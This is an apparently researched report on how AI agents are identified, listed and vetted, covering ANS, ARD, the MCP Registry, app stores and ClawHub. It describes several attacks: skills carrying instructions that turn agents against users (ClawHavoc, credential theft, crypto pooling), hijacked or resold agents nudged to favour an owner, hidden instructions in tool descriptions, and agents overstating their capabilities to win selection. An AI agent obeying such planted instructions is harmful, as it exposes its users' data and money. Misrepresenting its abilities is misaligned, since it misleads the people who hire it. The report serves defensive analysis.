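Every change to the agent's code or configuration requires a new version number and a new registration. If version 1.0.1 turns out to be faulty, the firm has to register the 1.0.0 code again as 1.0.2 and revoke 1.0.1. Courtney and colleagues provide software that does all this with one command, because few developers would otherwise go through it for a one-line fix.

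The draft also provides for monitoring services, which compare an agent's live DNS records and published files with the log. They can report a mismatch but can't revoke anything. The registration authority must wait for reports from more than one monitor and then check the evidence itself before it has the agent removed from search results.

### What the hiring agent checks

According to Le Fil IA, a hiring agent makes three checks under the November specification, all tied to the same certificate. The log must contain the certificate for the agent being hired, the registration must be valid and unrevoked, and the provider must prove that it holds the matching private key.

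The travel agent can query the log directly, or it can work offline with a signed receipt and a short-lived status token that the provider supplies. The offline route is faster and keeps working if the log is down, but the agent may not learn of a revocation for up to two hours and ten minutes. It could therefore send a passport scan to a provider that had lost its registration two hours earlier, and the visa check, which takes only a minute, could be finished before the agent found out.

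Courtney and colleagues name three levels of checking. Bronze is the ordinary certificate check that a browser performs. At Silver, the hiring agent also compares the server certificate with a fingerprint in the domain's DNS records, which must be digitally signed using a system called DNSSEC. DNSSEC is optional in the November specification, and without it this comparison is unavailable. Gold adds the check against the log. The levels describe how carefully the hiring agent checked, so a provider that advertised itself as a "Gold agent" would be misusing the term, since another customer might have checked only its web certificate.

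The hiring agent's operator also has to decide which logs to trust. Docs.rs' *ans-verify 0.1.3*, the documentation for a software library that performs these checks, explains that a developer can restrict the library to a list of trusted logs. By default, the library accepts a log address on any domain. A thief could therefore use the DNS records of their own domain to direct the travel agent to a log that the thief also runs. Signed Agent Cards have a similar weakness, because a card's header can point to the thief's own key.

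Even an approved log depends on its operator. The same company may run both the registration authority and the log. An intruder who took over both could forge a registration with no independent check, as DigiNotar's intruder did. Courtney and colleagues propose regularly publishing the log's root hash on a separate public ledger, so that nobody could rewrite old entries. A forged registration would still look valid from the day it entered the log until somebody noticed it.

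### Four ways to deceive a hiring agent that uses ANS

Courtney and colleagues introduce their draft with the example of a look-alike domain. A company's payment agent must send $50,000 to a supplier, and an attacker has set up a similar domain with a valid web certificate. The attacker can also register that domain with ANS, because the attacker controls it and the minimum requirements for registration are deliberately low. The registration form has a field for a display name of up to 64 characters. The draft's list of checks before activation doesn't include comparing that name with the names of real companies, so an attacker could register visafirm-check.example and call the agent "Visa Firm".

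ANS makes this impersonation easier to discover, because the real firm can search the log for names like its own. It also protects a travel agent that already knows the right domain, perhaps from a contract or an earlier job. But a travel agent that finds the thief's agent in a search can still send the passport to the wrong company, even if every Gold-level check succeeds.

A hijacked domain is a harder case. Suppose a thief steals the password to the visa firm's account with its domain registrar and takes control of check.visafirm.example. The thief can then pass the ACME test and obtain a genuine web certificate. If the thief does nothing more, a travel agent that consults the log will see that the new certificate doesn't match the registered one. So the thief next registers a new version of the agent.

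The April draft handles this badly. When a different provider registers an agent at a domain that already has an active registration, the registration authority must treat it as a change of control and revoke the earlier registration. Read literally, the rule would cancel the victim's registration and leave the thief's in force. It makes sense for a domain that has been sold, but ACME can't distinguish a sale from a theft. Courtney and colleagues leave dispute arbitration to a later paper. The log would at least record when the takeover happened. A cautious travel agent could refuse to send passports to any provider whose registration had changed hands in the past month, though this would also turn away some honest buyers of domains.

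ANS offers little protection against false claims of capability. If the visa firm submits its Agent Card at registration, the log keeps a hash of the contents. If somebody also kept a copy of the card, the firm could not later deny having promised to check papers against this year's rules. That might help the traveller in a dispute, but it doesn't show that the promise was true. The firm can also link to outside evidence, such as an auditor's report on how it protects data. That report is relevant to the passport scan, but a data security auditor has no reason to test whether the agent knows consular rules. The 2025 design put a capability into every agent's name, and OWASP's version was supposed to validate that capability with cryptography. Courtney and colleagues instead limit ANS to identity and list zero-knowledge proofs under future work.

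Sine (2026), in *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting*, describes a company that relies on an AI procurement agent to compare suppliers. One of the suppliers buys the agent, keeps its software and domain name, and nudges it to recommend the supplier's own products. Sine, GoDaddy's chief strategy and legal officer, presents ANS as a way to detect the change of owner.

If the supplier buys only the agent and its domain, the domain gets a new registered owner. The April draft's monitors look for such changes in the registrars' public records, though those records often omit the owner's details for privacy reasons. If the supplier buys the whole company that runs the agent, the domain's registered owner stays the same, and the new management can pass every ACME test because the company still controls its domain.

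The nudge itself may also go undetected. ANS rules require a new version number when an agent's instructions change, but they rely on the operator to report the change. The monitors compare DNS records, cards and other published files, but don't examine the program that answers customers. An owner can therefore rewrite the agent's instructions to favour its own products without changing the version number. Courtney and colleagues claim only to prove "which version was declared and when", and list evidence about the running software as future work. Sine goes well beyond their claim in stating that a business can use ANS to verify whether an agent's software matches its registered version.

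After an undetected sale, a buyer who kept the agent's domain could also inherit years of good ratings. The draft lets rating services attach an agent's record to its domain so that an honest firm doesn't lose its history each time it fixes a bug.

### The case for domain names, and who makes it

Supporters of ANS reasonably argue for building on DNS because most businesses already own a domain, know how to manage it, and have customers who recognise it. A new naming system would start without these advantages. Sine argues that without an open standard, agents will end up in private networks where each company's agents work best with its preferred merchants. A small visa firm would then need approval from every large platform whose users it wanted to serve, whereas with ANS it needs only its domain.

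Unlike a plain web certificate, ANS also keeps a public history. A travel agent can see when a provider first registered, how often it has declared new versions and whether any of its registrations have been revoked. None of this proves good conduct, but an operator can't make a new registration look old.

ANS's supporters have a financial interest in it. GoDaddy sells domain names and certificates, and every ANS agent needs a domain. The project's 11 supporters include Cloudflare, which provides DNS services, and DigiCert, a CA. Rudra reports that GoDaddy staff hold three of the five seats on the committee that directs the project. The first election must take place within 12 months, and after it no company may hold half or more of the seats. A commercial interest doesn't make the argument wrong, since web certificates also grew up as a business, but it is a reason to check the marketing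 against the technical documents. In June, for example, the Linux Foundation promised that users could verify an agent's permissions, but according to the project's own site, each application decides what an agent may do.

Adoption is at an early stage. AGNTCY, a Linux Foundation project that runs an agent directory, can now check ANS identities, and a search tool called ANS Finder works with another discovery standard, ARD. Identity Digital, which runs domain-name registries, is developing a competing proposal, DNSid, that would also give each agent a lasting identity based on a domain. Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic protocols, joined its advisory council in July (Constantin, 2026, *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity*). If DNSid and ANS both survive, a hiring agent may have to support both.

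### Counting companies instead of agents

Requiring a domain does little to limit how many identities one operator can have. The owner of visafirm.example can create a1.visafirm.example, a2.visafirm.example and so on without paying for another domain, and ANS would accept each as a separate agent. Ratings are easy to fake when one operator can easily create many identities, so some proposals tie each agent to a principal, the person or company that answers for it.

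Courtney and colleagues suggest the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a 20-character code that identifies a company in international financial records. If agents carried LEIs, a rating service could combine the records of all the agents that belong to one company, whatever domains they used. If one operator's 500 fake customers all praised its visa checker, a service that grouped reviews by company would count them as one reviewer. Whitewashing would also become harder, because a new domain would not give the operator a new LEI.

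The operator could instead register 500 companies and get a certificate for each, which would cost $88,500 at the prices Carroll paid for "Stripe, Inc". That is too much for most dishonest visa checkers, but perhaps not for someone who hopes to steal millions. A shell company may also have no money to compensate an injured customer who sues.

The count is also wrong when a platform runs agents for other businesses. ANS's basic provider number identifies whoever controls the domain, so a thousand independent shops on one platform could look like a single principal. To distinguish them, the draft puts each shop's own LEI in its registration.

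ANS can't yet do any of this reliably. According to Le Fil IA, LEI support is among the postponed parts of the November specification, although the June announcement had featured it. Neither of the two identifier types now active, did:web and did:key, requires a legally registered company. A did:web identifier depends on a domain, and anyone can make a did:key identifier by generating a new key pair.

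### The privacy cost

Tying agents to the customers who use them creates a privacy risk. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, a report from an IETF meeting, Flanagan (2026) accepts that identification can help settle who is liable when an agent overspends or leaks a secret. But Flanagan worries about identifiers that would let different services link one person's activities. An airline's website can already record that somebody looked at flights. An agent's request might also reveal that the passenger has a medical condition and a limited budget, and is travelling to a job interview that her employer doesn't know about.

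The traveller with the visa problem is in a similar position. If her AI travel agent showed the same personal identifier to the visa checker, the airline and the hotel, those businesses could combine their records of her trip. None of them needs her name to know that an AI agent is making the request or that it has authority to pay. Flanagan points out that a service can often confirm an agent's authority without knowing who granted it.

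This suggests treating buyers and sellers differently. The visa checker's company asks strangers for passport scans, which weakens its claim to anonymity, so the visa checker could publish the company's identity. A traveller who pays in advance has a strong claim, so the travel agent could show only proof of payment. But the argument for counting principals also applies to reviewers, who are customers. Cryptographers have designed credentials that let a person prove to a service that she has not registered there before, without revealing who she is. These credentials could limit each person to one review, but someone would have to check each person once before issuing them.

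Even a system that identified only companies would reveal some of their activity. Anyone can read the ANS log to see which agents a firm operates and when it declares a new version. When a travel agent looks up a provider in the log, the log's operator may learn that the two are about to do business. The offline receipt avoids that lookup, but the travel agent then learns about revocations later. Courtney and colleagues advise directories to use search methods that hide the query, but they consider query privacy outside the registration authority's job.

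### Official work in the United States

American officials have begun to work on agent identity, so far mainly for the government's own systems. In August 2026 Doug Cossa, the intelligence community's chief information officer, called for a common identity system covering AI agents as well as people and devices, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). Cossa said the government had no unified way to establish an agent's identity across agencies, and he planned to begin testing tools that autumn. Agencies would use the system to decide what an agent may do with government data. An agency can require every agent on its network to enrol, which is far easier than getting unknown sellers on the open web to do so.

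In early 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST, asked for public comments on securing AI agents. Courtney and colleagues cite this request and the European Union's AI Act as signs that verifiable agent identity will become mandatory. Both are weak evidence for that. A request for comments imposes no duties, and the article of the AI Act they cite is about telling people when they are dealing with an AI system, which an operator can do without proving its own identity.

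Estonia hopes to be the first country to give AI agents an official digital identity, with limited powers to act for people and organisations, ICTjournal reported in June 2026 in *L'Estonie prépare une identité numérique officielle pour les agents IA*. A government that already issues digital identities to its citizens and companies could tie an agent directly to a citizen or company, without relying on control of a domain.

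## Agent directories: ARD, the MCP Registry and their rivals

A travel agent has to find some visa checkers before ANS can help check their domains, and it may start with only a description of the job. Several directories help with that search. They differ in who may list an agent, what they check about the publisher (the operator who lists the agent) and the agent's claimed skills, and how they remove a bad entry.

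### From a catalogue to a search result

Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD) is a proposed standard for publishing and searching lists of agents, tools and written skills. The first public draft came out in May 2026, and API Evangelist's *Agentic Resource Discovery* names eleven companies as contributors, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Salesforce. *ARD Specification* (Bu, Guha and Smith, 2026) changed how publishers describe an agent in version 0.91, the August revision, but left existing catalogues valid.

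An AI agent usually picks a tool by loading every available description into its model's prompt, which becomes impractical with thousands of tools. ARD moves the search to an outside service that returns only a few candidates. Bu, Courtney and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Resource Discovery Specification*, set out the steps in a May draft:

1. The visa firm writes a catalogue, a JSON file, and publishes it on its own domain at `/.well-known/ai-catalog.json`. Each entry gives an identifier, a display name, the type of resource, and either a link to the Agent Card or the card itself. The firm can add a description and a few sample requests, such as "check my papers for a student visa".
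2. A search service, which ARD calls a registry, finds the catalogue. It can try the standard address, or follow a pointer on the firm's website or in its DNS records.
3. The registry copies the entries into its index. It may use the sample requests to work out which searches each entry should match.
4. The travel agent sends the registry a request in ordinary language, with filters if it wants them. It gets back a ranked list, with a relevance score from 0 to 100 for each entry.
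5. The travel agent contacts a provider directly, using A2A or another protocol, and ARD has no further role.

A registry can also pass the request to other registries and merge their results with its own, or name other registries for the travel agent to try.

The publisher writes most of the text the score depends on, so an operator whose agent can only spot blank boxes could list popular requests as samples and still rank highly for them. Under the May draft, hiring agents must not treat the score as a sign of trustworthiness or safety. The rule is sensible, but a language model may still trust an agent scored 95 more than one scored 88.

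### Who checks the publisher's name

Every ARD identifier contains a domain. The visa checker's might be `urn:air:visafirm.example:travel:checker`. An impostor could put the same identifier in a catalogue on another site. According to Agentic Resource Discovery's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, the registry must therefore confirm that the catalogue is hosted on the named domain, or that a cryptographic identity ties the catalogue to that domain. Other judgements are up to the registry and the hiring agent, since ARD itself "verifies nothing and vouches for no one".

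The cryptographic identity goes in an optional trust block, which can also hold links to audit reports, a record of the agent's origins and a signature. The May draft's method for rejecting a false claim to google.com depends on this identity. Without a trust block, the registry can check the claim only against the catalogue's location.

The location is enough when the registry crawls the visa firm's own website, but not when people publish on someone else's. In one of the May draft's examples, a developer publishes a catalogue on GitHub Pages, a free hosting service. One entry is named after github.com and another after hf.co, a domain of the AI company Hugging Face, and neither has a trust block. A registry that applied the FAQ's rule strictly would reject both entries. If it accepted them, it would have no clear ground for refusing a stranger who used the same names.

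ARD doesn't require anyone to test the skills an agent claims. A travel agent can filter for providers with a SOC 2 report, in which an auditor assesses how a company protects data. But the filter only checks for a label that the publisher wrote, so somebody still has to open the report to see whether it is genuine and covers the listed agent.

Registries also have no common procedure for removing a bad entry, so one can drop a dishonest visa checker while others still list it. *ARD Finds the Agent, AID Proves It* (Agent Community, 2026) points out that a travel agent that accepts merged results therefore depends on the least careful registry among them.

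### When the key sits beside the catalogue

A signature in the trust block can fail to expose a tampered catalogue if the public key is on the same web server, which is the obvious way to set one up, according to specification.website's *Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD)*. An Agent Card that links to its own key has the same weakness. A thief who breaks into the visa firm's server can rewrite the catalogue, sign the trust block with a new key and replace the firm's public key to match. The signature check then passes, and so does the domain check, because the thief is using the firm's real website.

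The thief may not need a new key, because the signature covers only the trust block. The thief can edit the address in an entry to send customers to a hostile server and leave the signature intact. The site specification.website used to sign its own catalogue and stopped for these reasons. Its web certificate already showed that the file came from its domain, and the signature gave no extra protection against an intruder on the server.

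The solution is to keep the key where an intruder on the web server can't change it. The firm could publish it on a separate server or in a DNS record protected by DNSSEC, or the travel agent could use a copy it obtained independently. Agent Community promotes a system called AID, in which the firm publishes the key in DNS and the firm's agent proves that it holds the matching private key by signing a fresh challenge from the customer, so a thief can't reuse an old signature. But an intruder might find the private key if the agent runs on the web server, and somebody who hijacks the firm's domain account can change its DNS records.

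Agent Community also argues that ARD's identity options work only between organisations that already have a relationship. This is too strong, because one option, did:web, works for any public domain. However, a did:web key normally sits in a file on that domain's web server, so the circular case arises again.

### Few catalogues so far

API Evangelist's *ARD* (2026), a July survey, requested the catalogue file from 43,834 domains belonging to API providers. Of these, 37,751 were reachable, and nine publishers had a catalogue. None fully conformed to both ARD and the catalogue format it builds on, though four passed ARD's own test. Two had used an identifier prefix, `urn:ai`, that ARD later changed to `urn:air`.

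Only two of the eleven contributing companies, Hugging Face and Cisco, served a catalogue on any of their domains. A separate check in dri.es' *Helping agents discover my site search with Agentic Resource Discovery* found only Hugging Face's catalogue, but it covered only the companies' primary domains.

The survey also covered four registries, and none referred customers to a registry run by anyone else. The plan for many independent registries to share results had therefore barely begun, but ARD was only nine weeks old, so this is weak evidence about its prospects. Google promised support for ARD in its agent platform within months of the launch.

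### The MCP Registry

The MCP Registry is much larger. It lists tool servers rather than A2A agents, but a firm could offer its visa checker as a tool. The registry opened as a preview in September 2025 (Model Context Protocol, 2025) and was still a preview in late November 2026.

Anyone can publish a server to the MCP Registry after logging in through GitHub or proving control of a domain. According to the Model Context Protocol project's instructions, the server's name depends on which method the publisher uses. A GitHub user called alice can publish under `io.github.alice/`, and the owner of visafirm.example can publish under `example.visafirm/`. To prove control of the domain, the owner puts a public key in a DNS record or a file on the website, then signs in with the private key. Only an owner of a GitHub organisation can publish in its name, so an ordinary employee can't overwrite the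 employer's listings.

These rules stop a stranger from taking the visa firm's exact name, but somebody could still open a GitHub account called visafirm-official. The MCP Registry's terms prohibit listings that falsely imply a link to another organisation, and enforcement depends largely on complaints.

The MCP Registry holds descriptions of servers, not their code, and leaves security scanning to other services. Under its moderation policy, the maintainers remove illegal content, malware, spam and servers that don't work. They keep low-quality servers and those with security vulnerabilities, so a visa checker that worked but gave bad advice could stay listed. They advise users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". The spam rule covers one kind of capability misrepresentation, in which a description full of marketing copy is attached to an unrelated program.

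Users can report a malicious server on GitHub and to the store that hosts the software, according to Model Context Protocol's *Frequently Asked Questions*. If the registry's maintainers agree, they mark the entry as deleted, but its description usually remains available. Operators of other directories that copied the entry must notice the change and decide whether to remove their copies.

A published version can't change, but the publisher can add a new version that points elsewhere. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, compared every version in the registry in August 2026. It held 21,643 servers, of which 8,900 had more than one version. Among those 8,900:

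- 51% had changed their description, software package or address.
- 36% had rewritten the description, which was the most common change and probably often harmless.
- 370, or 4.2%, had moved their address to a different host while keeping the same name.

The last figure probably understates how often hosted servers move, because only about 36% of version records list a remote address. Kraishan thinks most moves were routine changes of hosting. But a hiring agent can't tell from the registry whether a server has moved or somebody has taken it over, and MCP has no way to notify the server's existing customers.

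At least half of the servers that changed did so within a day of first publication, so a review at listing would often have been out of date by the next day. The registry also doesn't record the definitions of a server's tools, so an operator can change what a tool does without leaving a trace there. Kraishan recommends that client software save a server's host and package fingerprint at first use and warn the user if either changes.

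Kraishan also scanned the source code of 14,353 servers. After correction for false alarms, about 7.6% had a serious weakness, most often a server left open to the network without proper access controls. The scan found no overt cases of the hidden instructions in tool descriptions that researchers have demonstrated in laboratories, but it would have missed disguised ones. A project's number of GitHub stars was almost unrelated to its number of weaknesses, so popularity would be a poor way to rank these servers by safety.

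### DNS-AID, AGNTCY, NANDA and Entra

The Linux Foundation (2026) launched DNS-AID in May to let organisations publish their agents in DNS, without a central registry. The draft *DNS for AI Discovery* (Mozley, Williams and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes customers who know which agent they want, those who know only the organisation, and those who know only the capability they need. It concentrates on the first two groups, so it would help the travel agent find the visa firm's checker but not the firm itself. The draft was due to expire on 28 November 2026 unless renewed.

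AGNTCY's Agent Directory Service spreads its records over many computers. Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions*, explain that it files each record under a hash of the contents, so nobody can alter a record without changing its address. Publishers sign their records and choose skills from a shared list. The list makes two visa checkers easier to compare, but it doesn't show that either can read a bank statement. Any participating registry can hold an identical copy of a record, which helps if one fails but also means that no single operator can withdraw a dishonest record everywhere. AGNTCY (2026) demonstrated in June that the directory can answer ARD searches.

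The NANDA Index, a research project associated with MIT, points to files called AgentFacts. These can contain signed credentials in which another organisation vouches for a claim about an agent. The claim could be that the agent has a particular skill, which a domain name check can't confirm. A travel agent would have to know which issuers to trust, since a dishonest operator could set up an issuer to vouch for its own agent.

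Microsoft Entra Agent ID is a managed directory for agents within an organisation. Administrators use it to set rules on what each agent may access. It is designed more for controlling a company's own agents than for finding and hiring outside ones.

The table's details on NANDA and Entra come from Singh and colleagues' 2025 survey. The group includes staff from Cisco, which started AGNTCY, and from MIT, so they are not neutral judges of the rivals.

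| Directory and status | Who may list | Check on the publisher | Check on claimed skills | Removing a bad entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARD: proposal, August 2026 | anyone with a web catalogue, if a registry accepts it | domain in the identifier | none required; can link to audits | each registry decides |
| MCP Registry: preview, November 2026 | anyone with a GitHub account or domain | control of the account or domain | none before listing | maintainers mark it deleted |
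| DNS-AID: project and draft, May 2026 | any domain owner | control of DNS records | none | the owner deletes the record |
| AGNTCY: serving ARD searches, June 2026 | publishers with access to a participating directory | signature and record of origin | shared skill list, no test | no single operator can remove every copy |
| NANDA: research design, 2025 | operators, through a decentralised index | signed identity data | credentials from third parties | an issuer can revoke its credential |
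| Entra Agent ID: company product, 2025 | the organisation using it | the organisation's own accounts | left to the organisation | an administrator blocks the agent |

### Interviewing the candidates

A directory could question agents before recommending them. Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues (2025) tried this in *AgentHub* while developing a prototype registry. They ran eight A2A agents in four pairs with overlapping skills, and wrote 24 requests that several agents might handle but that suited one best. One request was for an agent to diagnose crashes that occur only when many users are active at once.

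| Method | Best agent ranked first | Best agent in top three | Time per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search of the Agent Cards | 83.3% | 95.8% | 0.57 seconds |
| Search, then interviews | 73.6% | 98.6% | 101 seconds |

The interviews made the first choice worse and took about 180 times as long. They improved the top three, but by less than one request out of 24. The experiment gives no reason to rely on interviews for choosing a provider, though it had too few agents and requests to show that they never help.

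Pautsch and colleagues add that agents misrepresented their capabilities in ways that could win selection. They mention this in one sentence, without a count or an example. This misrepresentation may help explain the poor result, since a general-purpose agent that claims it can do a task sounds as suitable as a specialist. It needn't be deliberate, because a language model can overrate its own abilities.

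Pautsch and colleagues propose adding agents that deliberately inflate their claims. They would measure whether evidence requirements and behaviour checks detect these agents and lower their ranking. They also plan to measure how often vague entries pass the checks at publication, whether people and agents interpret an entry's promises the same way, and whether better evidence predicts success on real tasks. They scheduled the tests with inflated claims for June to August 2026.

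The evidence would come in records, each tied to one version of an agent and listing the test procedure, inputs and results so that others could repeat the test. The visa firm might show how many planted errors version 1.0 found in 200 sample applications. Version 1.1 would need a new record. This would make outdated evidence easier to spot, but the firm could still test a strong model and serve customers with a cheaper one.

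### Open listing or a company directory

Open listing, as in ANS, lets a new visa firm list itself without asking large platforms for permission. A good specialist can reach customers who have never heard of it, and customers get more choice. Pautsch and colleagues worry that without open contribution and transparent rules, directories will become closed systems under a few vendors, who could remove competitors without explanation.

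A closed company directory gives up most of that choice in return for control. An outsider can't flood it with 500 agents, or return under a new name, unless an administrator lets them in. Google's Agent Registry, for example, lets a company fix which versions of tools its agents use and restrict the outside services they contact. Fixing versions addresses the silent changes that Kraishan found, at least for tools whose code the company can hold fixed. A remote provider can still change its program without changing the address.

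Control takes staff time, and the approved list may lack a visa checker. Approval also doesn't show that an agent is skilled if the administrator checked only the supplier's name and contract. Even quick removal can cause harm. Pautsch and colleagues recall the left-pad incident at npm, a registry of software packages, where removing one trivial package disrupted thousands of projects that depended on it.

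A closed directory makes more sense for jobs where one bad choice does lasting harm, such as handling passport scans. For a weather forecast, an open directory is the better fit because the customer risks little and can compare several answers. A traveller without an employer's directory could use a public registry that lists only vetted providers, though she would then depend on that registry's standards.

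ARD lets a company combine its own registry with a public one. In an example by Bu and colleagues, a user wants to book a flight to Tokyo and file an expense report. The user's agent finds the expense service in the company's registry, then follows a referral to a public registry for the flight. The company's registry could instead query the public one and return a single merged list. Each result in the draft's sample list names the registry it came from, and an agent that ignored that field could mistake a provider from the public registry for one the company had approved.

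## App stores and ClawHub: approval before listing

A public registry that listed only vetted providers would work much like a phone's app store. Apple and Google have inspected apps before release for well over a decade, and they can later remove an app or ban its developer. ClawHub, a store of add-ons for AI agents, opened with far weaker checks, and criminals began uploading malware almost at once.

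### What Apple and Google check

Both stores check the developer first. A firm that wants to publish a visa app must prove its identity and pay a fee, which is $99 a year at Apple and $25 once at Google. Companies also supply a D-U-N-S number, an identifier from a commercial business register. An honest firm can do this easily, but an operator who wanted 500 separate accounts would need 500 identities that passed inspection.

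Software then scans the app for signs of malicious behavior, and human reviewers examine it with help from AI models. Google runs more than 10,000 safety checks on each app and repeats checks after publication. Apple reviews updates as well as new apps, and uses AI to flag suspicious changes for its reviewers.

Apple evaluated more than 9.1 million submissions in 2025 and rejected over 2 million of them, according to its *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026). It rejected over 443,000 for privacy violations and over 371,000 for spam, copying or misleading users. Apple also turned away 138,000 would-be developers and closed 193,000 developer accounts over fraud concerns. In the same year, Google blocked more than 1.75 million apps and banned over 80,000 developer accounts (Google, 2026).

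These totals show that the stores reject many submissions, but they are poor measures of safety. A rejected developer may have made an honest mistake, and can correct the app and submit it again. Google's count fell from 2.36 million in 2024, and Engadget's *Google Play used AI to help block 1.75 million bad apps* reports that Google attributes the fall to its defences deterring criminals from trying. The count would also fall if Google had become worse at catching bad apps. Neither company publishes independently audited figures, as IBTimes UK's *Apple's App Store released its annual report* points out, and no store can count the bad apps it misses.

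Review is also better at finding malware than bad advice. A reviewer can check that a visa app runs and roughly matches its description, but is unlikely to know whether it applies this year's consular rules correctly.

### What got past the reviewers

Outside researchers Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge (2021) tried to measure how many unwanted apps get past the stores' vetting. *How Did That Get In My Phone?* used a security company's records from 12 million Android devices between June and September 2019. Google Play accounted for 67% of unwanted app installations, a category that covers malware and milder nuisances, because it accounted for 87% of all installations. Other app stores accounted for about 6% of all installations but more than 10% of the unwanted ones, so an app installed from one of them was over twice as likely to be unwanted as one from Google Play. Vetting probably explains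 part of that gap, though dishonest developers may also prefer the smaller stores for other reasons.

Google's store for Chrome extensions, small programs that add features to the browser, has a less reassuring record. *What is in the Chrome Web Store?* (Hsu, Tran and Fass, 2024) found that extensions containing malware had stayed in the store for 380 days on average. That average covers only the extensions that somebody eventually caught. Google responded that malware made up less than 1% of installations from the store in 2024. Both can be true, because a small share of a very large store's installations can still expose many people to malware over a year.

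An extension can also turn harmful long after approval. The Great Suspender, which saved memory by putting idle browser tabs to sleep, had about two million users when its developer sold it to an anonymous buyer in June 2020. That October the new owner issued an update that could run code from an outside server, and the code did not appear in the project's public source. Existing users received the update automatically. Google disabled the extension in February 2021 because it contained malware.

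Phone apps have the same problem. In 2025 Apple removed nearly 59,000 apps that had passed review as something harmless, such as a puzzle or a calculator, and were then changed to commit financial fraud.

### The ClawHavoc campaign

OpenClaw is an AI agent that people run on their own computers. According to VirusTotal (2026), a malware-scanning service owned by Google, OpenClaw can execute commands, open files and send data over the internet. Users extend it with skills, most of which they get from ClawHub. A skill is a folder containing a file called SKILL.md, which gives the agent instructions in ordinary language. Some skills also include scripts for the agent to run.

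A phone confines each app to its own area and asks the user before letting the app use the camera or contacts. A skill has no such limits by default, because the agent follows the skill's instructions with all of its own access. Unless the user has confined OpenClaw, that access covers nearly everything on the computer.

According to VPNCentral's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills*, anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could publish on ClawHub. Attackers signed up in late January 2026 and uploaded hundreds of skills that posed as cryptocurrency wallet trackers, YouTube summarisers, trading bots and similar tools. Another 29 had names similar to that of ClawHub's command-line program, to catch people who mistyped it.

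The documentation looked professional, but its "Prerequisites" section listed another program that the skill supposedly needed, and that program was the malware. On a Mac it was usually Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It collects saved passwords, browser data, chat logs and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. The Windows malware could record keystrokes.

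The security company Koi (2026) uncovered the campaign when its researcher Oren Yomtov and an OpenClaw agent named Alex audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. They found 341 malicious skills, 12% of the store, and traced 335 of them to a single campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc. Antiy's *ClawHavoc* dates the discovery to 1 February. The other six malicious skills used different methods. One posed as a weather tool and sent the agent's stored credentials to an outside address. Two were working tools for a betting market that gave an attacker control of the computer whenever someone ran a search.

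By 16 February the store had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi's count of malicious skills had reached 824. VPNCentral reports 1,184 malicious packages by 5 February, all from 12 accounts, one of which had published 677. This is hard to reconcile with Koi's lower count eleven days later, so the campaign's exact size is uncertain. If the number of accounts is roughly right, though, the attackers had little need for a Sybil attack. A limit on how many skills a new account could publish would have forced them to create many more accounts.

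### What ClawHub changed

*Malicious ClawHub Skills* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported that OpenClaw announced a partnership with VirusTotal in February as part of a wider security effort. According to OpenClaw, ClawHub now computes a fingerprint of each skill and looks it up in VirusTotal's database of known files. If VirusTotal has not analysed the skill before, ClawHub uploads the whole package, and a language model summarises what its code and instructions do. ClawHub automatically approves skills with a benign verdict, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks malicious ones. It also rescans every active skill daily.

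OpenClaw admitted that this was "not a silver bullet". A skill can tell an agent in plain English to do something harmful without containing anything a virus scanner would recognise.

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, looked for harmful skills that the new checks had missed between February and May and found five still available. Two delivered password-stealing malware to Macs using the same kind of fake prerequisite as ClawHavoc, yet one of them had a "Pass" from ClawHub's automated audit. A third evaded the scanners. The other two made money for their publishers without conventional malware. One of these had users' agents pool cryptocurrency in the publisher's wallet for a scheme to inflate a token's price. OpenClaw deleted the skills and banned the accounts, but accounts are free, so a banned publisher can open another.

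In June ClawHub began checking each skill before publication. An AI reviewer called ClawScan rates the skill as clean, suspicious or malicious, based on the skill's origin, its moderation history and the results of three scanners: VirusTotal, ClawHub's own fixed rules, and SkillSpector, a tool from the chipmaker NVIDIA. Every skill comes with a Skill Card that lists its publisher, abilities and scan results. OpenClaw states that ClawHub verifies the contents of a Skill Card, whereas an operator writes its own Agent Card. The checks do not test how well a skill does its work.

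### Why the audits disagree

Estimates of how many skills are dangerous range from well under 1% to nearly half. The highest comes from ClawHub's own scanners, based on reports that Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues collected in March for *Context Matters* (2026). The security company Snyk audited skills from two stores in early February, and *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined skills from two others. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) uses the strictest definition, counting a skill as malicious only if the harm looks intentional.

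| Source | Skills | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holzbauer and colleagues | ClawHub, March 2026 | warnings from the store's scanners | 46.8% |
| Liu and colleagues | 31,132 from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, December 2025 | at least one weakness, careless or deliberate | 26.1% |
| Snyk | 3,984 from ClawHub and skills.sh, February 2026 | at least one critical security issue | 13.4% |
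| OpenClaw | 67,453 from ClawHub, June 2026 | a final verdict of "malicious" | 0.3% |
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 from public registries | harm that looks intentional | 0.16% |

The figures differ mostly because the sources counted different things. Liu and colleagues included skills that could install an untested version of another program, which is careless but common. Only 5.2% of the skills they examined had patterns that strongly suggested malice. Snyk's 13.4% represents 534 skills with a critical problem, but the same audit confirmed only 76 malicious payloads (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*). Even the strictest figure, 0.16%, may be too high. Yang, Ying and colleagues reviewed the 157 skills behind it and could confirm malicious intent in only 95 (*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, 2026).

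The date and the store also affect the counts. Snyk's audit included ClawHub and took place during the ClawHavoc campaign, while Liu and colleagues collected their skills from other stores before the campaign. OpenClaw's count came after months of removals, so it probably understates how many malicious skills people had tried to publish.

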